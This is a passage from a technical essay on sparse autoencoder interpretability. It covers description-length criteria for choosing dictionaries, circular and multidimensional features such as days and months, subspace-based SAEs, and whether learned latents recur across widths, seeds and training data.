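The last figure is too high. Naming one of the $50{,}257^{128}$ possible inputs takes 1,999 bits, and the bound adds 7 for the strength, for a total of 2,006. In the comments on an *Interpretability as Compression* post, one of the authors confirmed that they had multiplied by 7 instead of adding it, and pointed out that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE's 1,405. The SAE's figure is also higher than necessary, because it includes bits for the order of the active latents, which does not matter. Ramírez and Sapiro's code for listing active components would reduce it to about 1,117 bits.

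The comparison also favors the SAE, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing.

Leaving the decoder out of the description length causes a more serious problem. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for each of a billion tokens in a dataset. Naming the right latent takes only 30 bits, far fewer than 1,405, and the reconstruction is perfect. But the decoder would have to store 768 numbers for every token, as many as the raw activations contain. Only counting the decoder's bits, or testing on new text, rules out this kind of memorization. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) partly accounts for the decoder's size by adding a penalty for each component that the code uses at all.

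### The experiment on handwritten digits

To choose a dictionary in practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues follow five steps:

1. Set the largest acceptable error.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and sparsities that stay within it.
3. Round the activations more and more coarsely until the error becomes too large. This gives the precision.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded activations and add the entropies up.
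5. Choose the SAE with the lowest total.

They tested this on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, with SAEs that all had a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. About 5 bits per active latent were enough. The narrow SAEs with a high L0 had latents for small fragments that could belong to many digits, and they used most of their bits on activation strengths. The wide SAEs with a low L0 had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and their codes were long because of the bits needed to identify the active latents. The SAE with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

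Strokes are a sensible way to break down digits, which supports the method, but the team judged the latents by eye, and MNIST has no known set of correct features to compare them with. Training many SAEs to find the best one also takes a lot of compute. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this search by including entropy in the training objective.

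### When a third latent pays for itself

The same accounting can settle whether to merge or split latents in a particular case. Suppose that features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, always at the same strength, and occur together on a share $q$ of all tokens. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B. Another has three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B". The "A and B" latent points along the sum of the other two directions. Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly.

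Sparsity always favors the second dictionary, because its L0 is $0.2 - q$ instead of 0.2. The description lengths are

$$\text{two latents: } 2H(0.1) \qquad \text{three latents: } 2H(0.1-q) + H(q).$$

| A and B together ($q$) | Two latents | Three latents | Shorter code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits | Two |
| 2.46% | 0.938 bits | 0.938 bits | Equal |
| 8% | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits | Three |

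A and B would occur together 1% of the time by chance, so at that rate a separate latent for the combination seems pointless, and adding one increases the description length. The crossover at 2.46% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. A longer version of *Interpretability as Compression* gives a rule of thumb that two latents are typically better if the correlation is below the frequency of each feature, here 0.10.

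MDL does much less to prevent splitting among rare features. If A and B are each present on 1% of tokens, the third latent shortens the description once B is present on 2.7% of the tokens where A is present, compared with about 25% in the example above. Most latents in the GPT-2 dictionary that Dorrell tested are active on fewer than 1% of tokens.

The bits needed to describe the decoder offset this saving a little. An extra direction with 768 numbers at 8 bits each takes 6,144 bits. When A and B are common and occur together on 8% of tokens, the third latent saves that many bits after about 24,000 tokens. If each feature is present on one token in 100,000 and four fifths of their occurrences coincide, saving that many bits takes about 46 million tokens.

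MDL also applies to a clean split. Suppose a parent fires on 6% of tokens and its three children on 2% each. Encoding when the parent fires takes 0.327 bits per token, and encoding when each of the children fires takes 0.424 in total. If the children have the same direction, merging them saves about 0.1 bits per token without making the reconstruction less accurate. If their directions differ, as they probably do for base64 letters and digits, the merged latent reconstructs less accurately, and the merge is acceptable only if the error stays within the tolerance.

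*Interpretability as Compression* similarly distinguishes desirable splitting, which adds a direction for a concept the dictionary had not yet represented well, from undesirable splitting, which only recombines existing directions to lower L0.

### What can reverse the result

The A-and-B calculation depends on coding each latent separately. In the three-latent dictionary, if "A only" is on, the other two latents must be off, but coding them separately still uses bits on them. The two dictionaries contain the same information about whether A and B are present, so a code that used all the dependence between latents would give both the same description length, 0.938 bits at 1% and 0.680 bits at 8%.

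The entire difference between the dictionaries thus comes from coding each latent separately, which favors whichever set of latents is closer to statistical independence. Separate coding makes sense if the goal is latents that people can interpret one at a time. If the code for B may depend on whether A is on, two latents take 0.680 bits at 8%, slightly less than the 0.685 bits for three separately coded latents, so the two-latent dictionary now gives the shorter description.

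A code for a parent and child can also change the result. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example of animals and birds. Suppose animals are present on 10% of tokens and birds on 4%:

| Latents | How the sender codes them | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird" | Separately | 0.711 |
| "Animal other than a bird" and "bird" | Separately | 0.570 |
| "Animal" and "bird" | "Bird" only when "animal" is on | 0.566 |

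With separate coding, MDL strongly favors the second row, which is what absorption produces. With the parent-child code, MDL favors keeping the general animal latent, but only by 0.004 bits. Even this small advantage would disappear if the code for the second row took into account that its two latents never fire together, so description length is weak evidence for a hierarchy.

If A and B vary in strength, each active latent needs $B$ extra bits to record its strength at the chosen precision, and using one latent instead of two on the shared tokens saves $qB$ bits. At a co-occurrence of 1%, three latents therefore give a shorter description than two once $B$ exceeds about 1.6 bits. With the 7 bits of the GPT-2 example, two latents take 2.34 bits and three take 2.28, even though A and B are independent. This saving holds only if the two strengths keep the same ratio whenever A and B occur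 together. Otherwise a single latent cannot reconstruct both accurately, and the error rises.

Removing activation strengths altogether can make some latents fire too often. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) forced every latent to be 0 or 1. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Reconstruction got worse, and in one layer of a small language model some latents fired on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the ordinary version fired on more than 10%. The very frequent latents were hard to interpret, and Quirke and colleagues suspect that they hold information that weak activations would normally carry. These latents also lengthen the description, since recording whether a latent is on takes a full bit per token when it fires half the time.

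Different error tolerances may favor different dictionaries. A commenter on the *Interpretability as Compression* post asked whether one SAE could be better when few bits are used and another when many are. The authors expected this to happen when all latents have the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously.

A result at one error tolerance is therefore incomplete. For example, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose units are small blocks of dimensions, using activations from the image model DINOv3. At the one error tolerance it reports, the block dictionaries needed fewer bits at every width and sparsity, and blocks of two to four dimensions were best.

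The best number of latents under MDL can also depend on the choice of text. If A and B occur together on 1% of tokens in news articles and 8% in computer code, using two latents gives the shortest description for news and using three gives the shortest for code, although the network is the same.

### Short codes and the network's own units

The shortest code for a network's activations may use units that the network itself doesn't use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post from Apollo Research, illustrates this with blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use color and shape separately, but an SAE with four latents will learn the sparser code, which has one latent for each combination.

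The post argues that this code is also shorter, and calculating the length with each latent coded separately gives the same result. If each kind of object is present on 1% of tokens and no two appear together, four latents for the combinations take 0.323 bits per token, while latents for the two colors and two shapes take 0.566. Choosing by MDL would therefore give the wrong units by a wide margin. Every object has both a color and a shape, so the features are strongly correlated, which is when latents for combinations gave the shorter code in the A-and-B calculation.

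Compression can also favor hedging in a narrow dictionary. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) studies this using L0 in place of bits. It shows that requiring each latent to match a single feature never improves the best achievable balance of sparsity and error, and can make it worse.

A small case shows why. Suppose there are three features with perpendicular directions of length one, each present on a share $p$ of inputs, but only two latents. A dictionary that represents two of the features and ignores the third has an average squared error of $p$. Another dictionary has one latent for A and B combined and one for C. It makes an error of 1 whenever exactly one of A and B is present, so its average error is $2(p-q)$, where $q$ is again the share of inputs with both. The mixed dictionary is better if

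$$q > p/2,$$

that is, if more than half of the occurrences of A come with B.

This differs from Chanin and colleagues' explanation of hedging, which stressed correlation. Three independent features that are each present on 60% of inputs are uncorrelated, but mixing two of them, A and B, reduces the error from 0.60 to 0.48. If each feature is instead present on 1% of inputs, and A and B occur together on 0.4%, their correlation is 0.39 and mixing them raises the error. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that correlation is at best a proxy for how often features occur together. Their results on which features get mixed assume perpendicular features that are either on or off, and the researchers do not claim that the exact formulas hold for real activations.

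*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls description length "Conciseness" and treats it as only one of several virtues of a good explanation. The Apollo post proposes using information about how the network uses its activations to choose units. This information can come from other layers or from the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses the weights and applies the idea of a short description to the network's mechanisms. It divides the weights into components and looks for a set of which only a few are needed on any input.

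## Deciding between separate latents and one multidimensional feature

Some features may need two or more numbers to describe, but choosing between one latent and several assumes that every feature is a single direction. The latents around a multidimensional feature can each mark one of its possible values, as 12, 3, 6 and 9 mark four of the positions on a clock face, rather than being duplicates or separate concepts. But any two latents span a plane, so we need a way to tell a real two-dimensional feature from an arbitrary pair.

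### Features that do not break down

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that assigns $d$ numbers to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions:

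- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of places are an example.
- **Mixture:** $b$ is zero on a share $w$ of the inputs, and these inputs do not overlap with the rest, so $p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$, where $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$. Dog breeds are an example if each breed has its own direction.

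A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes its coordinates independent or places part of its distribution on a line. A position on a circle is irreducible because its horizontal coordinate allows at most two vertical coordinates, so the two are never independent, and a straight line meets the circle in at most two points.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the team uses two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the parts over all rotations, where mutual information is the number of bits that one part reveals about the other:

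$$S(f) = \min I(a;b)$$

The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that fits inside a thin band:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; \Pr\Big( |v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]} \Big)$$

An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. In two dimensions, the team estimates $S$ by trying 1,000 angles and finds the band for $M_\epsilon$ by gradient descent, with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

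The days of the week show how the mixture index works. If each day had its own perpendicular direction and all were equally common, a band around zero on the Monday direction would contain the other six days, so the index would be at least 86%. Seven exact points on a heptagon score 29%, because a line can pass through two of them. A continuous circle scores about 22%, so the heptagon is much closer to the circle than to seven separate directions. But the heptagon would still be a mixture under the strict definition, since two sevenths of the inputs lie exactly on a line. Calling it a single feature therefore depends on the index, which softens that definition and has no agreed cutoff. Engels and colleagues concede that the degree of reducibility may be subjective.

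### Circles for days, months and years

Engels and colleagues looked for candidate multidimensional features by clustering the decoder directions of SAEs for GPT-2 by cosine similarity. They rebuilt the activations using only the latents in one cluster at a time, then calculated two scores for the results on pairs of principal components. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in the right order, and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. When the scores were combined another way, the months fell to 105th, so the scores are better for choosing which clusters to inspect than for deciding whether a cluster is one multidimensional feature.

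The circles mostly appear in the second and third components. The first component measures overall intensity, which sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape resembles a cone.

A circular plot can also be misleading. Seven equally different alternatives span six dimensions, but they also form a regular heptagon when projected onto a suitable plane. That projection captures only a third of their variance, so measuring the variance outside the plane can help identify this case. Calendar order around the circle is better evidence than the circle itself, because nothing would make unrelated alternatives appear in that order.

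The strongest evidence comes from tasks that use the circle. The language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 31 and 29 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 and 143 of 144 similar prompts about months. Engels and colleagues moved the activation for the starting day or month to another point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 day problems and 10 of the 144 month problems right, so finding a circle in the activations is not enough to show that a network calculates with it.

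Positions between days are also meaningful. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" toward Tuesday. But the team found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Whether the children fire together

A test that takes less compute uses only the latents' activations. Suppose a broad latent splits into three children. If the children often fire together in varying proportions, they may span a shared subspace, as amounts of red, green and blue define a color. If they fire together no more often than unrelated latents do, they are alternatives, like breeds of dog.

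The test fails when latents tile a curve. If eight latents are spaced evenly around a circle and each fires within 45 degrees of its own direction, each shares half its range with each of its two neighbors and nothing with the other five, so 20 of the 28 pairs never fire together. If each latent fired only within 22.5 degrees, no two would fire together, and the test would classify the circle as eight alternatives.

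*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways that SAE latents can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a few latents span the whole manifold and fire together. In shattering, each latent covers a separate stretch and fires without the others. Dilution mixes the two, with many redundant latents covering overlapping stretches. SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some tracked the last digit and so fired every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

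The same work proposes looking for strong dependence of either sign. It records each latent as $s_i = 1$ when on and $-1$ when off, then fits an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i b_i\, s_i + \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

The $b_i$ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling $K_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents, controlling for all the others. Latents that span a shape together have positive couplings, and latents that tile it have negative ones. On nine latents, three each for colors, days and temperature, the couplings clearly separated the families, while decoder cosine did not. This was an easy test because the researchers picked the latents using labeled examples. A search without labels recovered colors, temperature and political bias, and also found a group for uncertainty in scientific measurements.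 The researchers still describe grouping latents after training as a workaround.

We can't tell from a negative coupling whether latents tile a curve or represent real alternatives, since latents for commas and periods also exclude each other. Absorption can also hide a co-occurrence by keeping the parent latent from firing, as happened in a toy model in *Broken Latents*.

Frequent co-occurrence has the opposite problem, because separate concepts can appear together. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this on artificial data with 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. They trained an SAE, grouped its latents using two methods based on firing statistics, and measured how much of each feature's variance the best group explained. The averages for the two methods fell from 0.60 and 0.65 when features occurred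 independently to 0.41 and 0.59 when some features tended to occur together.

The pattern of overlap between latents is more informative than the average overlap. When latents lie along a curve, the ones that overlap tend to form a chain or ring, and some inputs fall between neighbors, like "very late on Monday". Latents for commas and periods should have neither this pattern nor inputs that fall between them.

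### Why one curve can attract many latents

The number of latents in such a family says little about how many concepts it contains. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain this by treating training as a way of dividing a fixed number of latents among features. (A manifold here is a continuous shape such as a curve or surface.) If feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs and has $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

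$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

The next latent should go wherever it lowers this sum most. An on-off feature gains nothing from a second latent. For a feature that lies on a circle, adding latents keeps lowering the loss, because each can cover a shorter arc with a sparser code.

Suppose a circle is present on 10% of tokens and its loss falls as $n^{-0.25}$, where $n$ is the number of latents it has. An on-off feature is present on one token in a million, and its first latent lowers its loss from 1 to 0, which reduces the average loss by one in a million. The next latent on the circle reduces the average loss by about $0.1 \times 0.25 \times n^{-1.25}$, which stays above one in a million until the circle has about 3,300 latents. The rare feature gets its first latent only after that point. If the circle's loss fell as $n^{-1}$, this would happen when the circle had about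 316 latents.

More generally, let the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on every feature as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width. When it is smaller, that number grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

so a shrinking share of new latents goes to new features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million features.

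Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave this way, because neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ is known for a real network. The model also assumes that features have perpendicular subspaces and that no latent serves two features, and absorption violates the second assumption. When Michaud and colleagues let points vary in their distance from the center as well as their angle, the SAEs stopped improving once they had a few latents, and they did not tile the shape. The points in GPT-2's circles for days and months also vary in their distance from the center, so these circles may attract fewer latents than the model predicts.

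### Dictionaries built from subspaces

Another approach is to train a dictionary whose units are subspaces from the start. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, first work out how many ordinary latents a multidimensional feature requires. Let the feature have $d$ dimensions and strength $t$, and let at most $k$ latents be active for it, with $k$ less than $d$. If the error may not exceed $\varepsilon$, the number of directions must be at least

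$$C\,(t/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$$

for some constant $C$, provided that the feature fills at least a small patch of its subspace. For a circle with one active latent, an error of 10% takes 16 directions and an error of 1% takes 158, or about twice as many if activations cannot be negative. If two latents with positive or negative values may be active, two directions reconstruct every point exactly.

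The Subspace-Aware SAE (SASA) puts latents into groups, usually of six or eight. On each input it keeps the few groups with the largest overall activation. The latents inside a kept group can take any values without counting further against the sparsity limit. A further penalty shrinks unneeded directions within each group.

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that ordinary SAEs spread subspaces over too many latents. To support this, they clustered the decoder directions of two published dictionaries. For every cluster of more than three latents, they divided the number of latents by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the cluster's variance. The median was 1.67 latents per component for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2.

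These ratios are weaker evidence than they look. Ten latents that are all equally similar to one another, with no other low-dimensional structure, would give a ratio of 1.25, because eight components reach the 80% mark after subtracting the mean, as PCA normally does. Six such latents would give 1.5. The ratio for Mistral 7B is only slightly higher, while the ratio for GPT-2 makes shared subspaces more plausible.

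The absorption results are more direct. The table compares SASA with the best of three ordinary SAEs on GPT-2, all with 24,576 decoder directions. The ten concept families include weekdays, colors and countries.

| L0 | First letters, best ordinary SAE | First letters, SASA | Families, best ordinary SAE | Families, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9.1% | 10.7% | 32.0% | 5.5% |
| 120 | 21.7% | 11.3% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
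| 240 | 23.1% | 21.5% | 54.3% | 45.7% |

The large improvement on families partly reflects the scoring, which counts a whole SASA group as one unit but each ordinary latent separately. The first-letter test scores individual latents for both methods, and SASA has a clear advantage on it only at an L0 of 120. On Mistral 7B, first-letter absorption was 66.1% for the ordinary SAE and 25.9% for SASA, but the ordinary SAE was twice as wide and had an L0 of 285, compared with 80 for SASA. Absorption rose with L0 for all three ordinary SAEs in the GPT-2 comparison, so the difference in L0 may explain part of the difference in absorption on Mistral 7B.

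A fairer test allowed each dictionary six directions per family and measured how often these correctly predicted which member was present, such as which weekday. SASA was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary SAE. However, SASA preserved the network's predictions slightly less well, and short descriptions of its groups were less accurate.

Subspace units can also capture a whole feature that other units split. In InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, individual neurons respond to curves at particular orientations, and SAE latents cover narrower ranges. *Structuring Sparsity* reports that one 16-dimensional block (its term for a group) covered every orientation. As a curve turned through a full circle, the block's output followed a loop that went around once, combined with smaller loops that went around two and three times. The three loops accounted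 for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. A flat circle would have only the first loop, so even this textbook example needs more than two dimensions.

Larger units do not guarantee one unit per feature. On their artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found features split between two nearly perpendicular blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Other blocks contained up to three unrelated linear features. In two vision models, most features were split over several blocks. One SASA group for GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. The group could be one feature for time or a merge of four features.

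Human labels help only partly. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used labeled objects in images to guide what each group represents. For object categories left out of the guidance, the best single group detected 66.1% of the image crops containing the object, and the remaining third still required some other group. A comparison dictionary without the full method detected 59.2% at a similar false alarm rate.

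### Sharp areas and gradients in the cortex

Brain mappers similarly disagree about whether the cortex consists of areas with sharp borders or of properties that change gradually. Constable (2026), in *Structure–function relationships across scales*, argues that borders are unclear outside the primary sensory and motor areas and that those in atlases correspond poorly to function. No species has a consensus atlas, and at least six atlases are in common use for macaques. Glasser and colleagues, by contrast, identified 180 areas using borders on which independent maps agree.

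An algorithm that must return a set number of regions cannot show whether a border exists, because it will divide a gradient too. If the connectivity of a strip of cortex changes steadily from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, k-means with four clusters puts borders at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Five clusters put them at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so every border moves. Yet the four regions explain 94% of the variance, and the averages of neighboring regions differ by about 3.5 times the standard deviation within each. Homogeneous regions and large differences between them therefore don't show that a border exists, which is one reason brain mappers also test their methods on smooth random maps.

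An SAE can divide a continuous feature in the same way. If the latents are slices of a continuum, widening the dictionary should move their boundaries, as adding the fifth cluster did. If they follow real categories, as latents for single weekdays may, the boundaries should mostly stay in place. The analogy is loose because k-means assigns each location to one region, while latents can overlap and training might not use the extra latents on this feature.

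Borders between brain regions can also depend on what the person is doing. Constable reports that parcels based on functional connectivity change with the task, reliably enough that the task can be predicted from them. Critics reply that a small local change may make the algorithm redraw the whole map. Constable answers that connectivity also changes within parcels even when the parcels are held fixed. Comparisons of latents across kinds of text should likewise cover changes within each group of latents as well as at its borders.

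### Choosing among one latent, several latents and a subspace

No single measurement is enough to make this decision, but those that take less work can rule out some options first. The order below combines the tests for latents with the lesson from gradients, though nobody appears to have validated the whole sequence.

1. **Collect the family.** Include latents with similar decoder directions and latents with strong couplings of either sign. Restricting the search to latents that fire together would miss a tiled curve.
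2. **Count the dimensions.** Rebuild the activations from the family alone and find the principal components. If nearly all the variation lies along one line, treat the family as one latent, using positive and negative values if needed. If the variation is spread evenly over almost as many dimensions as there are latents, keep them separate for now.
3. **Test whether the space breaks down.** If a few dimensions hold most of the variation, compute the separability and mixture indices there. A low separability index points to independent features that happen to occur together. A high mixture index points to alternatives.
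4. **Look between the latents.** Try inputs that should fall between two members, and see whether the activations land there and whether overlapping latents form a chain. Gaps favor separate latents, although a network can also use a few points on a circle as a single feature.
5. **Check that the network uses the space as a unit.** On a heptagon, the average of Monday and Wednesday points toward Tuesday. With seven perpendicular directions, it contains no Tuesday at all. If placing that average in the network makes it treat the day as Tuesday, the subspace is the better unit.
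6. **Keep the original latents when the results conflict.** Record the subspace as a possible group. One can still merge the latents later, whereas replacing them with a single latent loses the position within the subspace.

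## Checking whether units persist across widths, seeds and data

A unit that belongs to the network should reappear when someone trains another SAE on the same layer with a different width, random seed or training text. A unit that appears in only one SAE may be an accident of that training run. Reappearance doesn't prove that a unit belongs to the network, because two SAEs can share the same mistake.

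### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths by a procedure they call stitching, which moves latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one:

1. For each latent in the wide SAE, find its highest decoder similarity to any latent in the narrow SAE.
2. If this similarity is below a threshold, label the latent novel and add it to the narrow SAE.
3. Otherwise, label it a reconstruction latent. Link it to every narrow latent above the threshold, and exchange each linked group as a whole.

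The exchange is necessary because a reconstruction latent repeats information already in the narrow SAE. Adding the latent without removing its counterparts would count that information twice, which tends to raise the reconstruction error, whereas adding a novel latent tends to lower it.

The team did this with eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, 657 latents in the SAE of width 1,536 had no counterpart at width 768, and adding all of them to the narrow SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on "make sure", and the most similar latents in the narrow SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrow SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs. The difference was 0.29 for the wide SAE, so the narrow SAE was incomplete and not just coarser.

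Exchanging groups almost always lowered L0. Some groups looked like ordinary splits, with one narrow latent linked to several wide ones. In others, one wide latent was linked to several narrow ones, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square" latents. Linked groups are good candidates for merging, but stitching doesn't show whether the network uses the narrow version or the wide one.

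The labels also depend on the threshold. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4, which better separated the latents that helped from those that did not. A latent labeled novel may also have taken over part of an older one. For example, if the narrow SAE had no counterpart to the "short" latent described earlier, stitching would classify that latent as novel without detecting that it had absorbed part of "starts with S".

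### Latents made of other latents

To test whether wide SAEs contain many combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a small SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them for each direction.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% in a space of this size, so the latents share parts. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The team also gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

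The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary narrow SAE. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an SAE of similar width and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE perform only slightly worse.

However, 45% of the variance remained unexplained. Much of it could be what makes each latent specific, since a network that stores facts about Einstein has to distinguish him from other famous German scientists. The ablation test suggested earlier for a "red triangle" latent would help show whether the network uses the unexplained part.

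Leask and colleagues conclude from stitching and the meta-SAE that SAEs do not find canonical units. Their evidence comes from two language models and does not include very large SAEs. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

### Retraining with a different seed

Learned features can also vary with the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two Top-K SAEs of width 32,768 on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the two SAEs' latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

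Only 42% of latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The overlap fell as the SAEs got wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training.

With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would be unmatched in all eight, so latents differ greatly in how easily they recur. Those without a match were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well, so a convincing label does not show that a latent will recur.

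*Position* reports a more optimistic result. It measures consistency by matching latents one-to-one and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. Top-K SAEs of width 16,384 on Pythia-160M reached 0.80. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of latents above a threshold rather than an average cosine. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree, and *Position* used training settings chosen because they gave high consistency.

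Latents that fired more often were more consistent. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for latents active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million and 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700 per million. So recurrence tests are least informative for rare latents, which make up much of a wide dictionary.

A latent may also fail to recur because the dictionary is too wide. *Position* reports an experiment on artificial data in which SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. The best-matching latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but latents from two runs had an average of 0.77 with each other. The SAEs had found the true features, but the surplus latents could learn different directions in each run.

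### When a group recurs but its members do not

The largest seed experiment used 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated each latent's chance of reappearing as

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a latent of cosine at least } 0.7 \text{ to latent } i}{95}.$$

They called a latent stable if this was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. The average was about 75%. The shares depended on the kind of SAE as well as on the network:

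| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Top-K | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-K | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Top-K | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The first row helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, found counterparts for 94% of latents when they compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal width. But the most repeatable SAE in the table also reconstructs the activations worst. An SAE chosen only for its stability could leave out whatever is hard to learn consistently.

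Individual unstable latents mattered less than stable ones. Removing them raised the reconstruction error only slightly, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to account for their lower firing rates. The descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments more often.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but the subspace they spanned together did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 80 with generic directions and 20 in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly in every run. In the plane, they learned different directions each time, and a latent reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

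We would expect this result from a multidimensional feature, because many sets of latents describe the same subspace equally well. If the members of a group change from seed to seed but their span stays the same, the span is a better unit than any of the latents. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents together had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, out of 768. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap a great deal, and no single feature is likely to be that large. Comparing spans across seeds would be more convincing for small families, such as the days of the week.

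More training removes only some of the instability. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share fell early in training and then leveled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Reconstruction is a poor guide to whether the latents have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents had a strict match, rising to 29% after 50 million tokens.

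Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents under certain conditions. Training must come close to one of the best solutions to the training objective, and all of those solutions must contain the same latents. The second condition is the most demanding, and whether it holds is the main question in the debate over canonical units.

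### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that under the right conditions the solution is unique. They start from the assumption that a network's representation of an input $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i,$$

where the $M$ directions $a_i$ are the atoms, the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero on any input. The atoms must also be distinct enough that sparse combinations do not nearly cancel. Formally, for some constant $\gamma > 0$ and every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

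$$\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert,$$

where $A$ is the matrix whose columns are the atoms.

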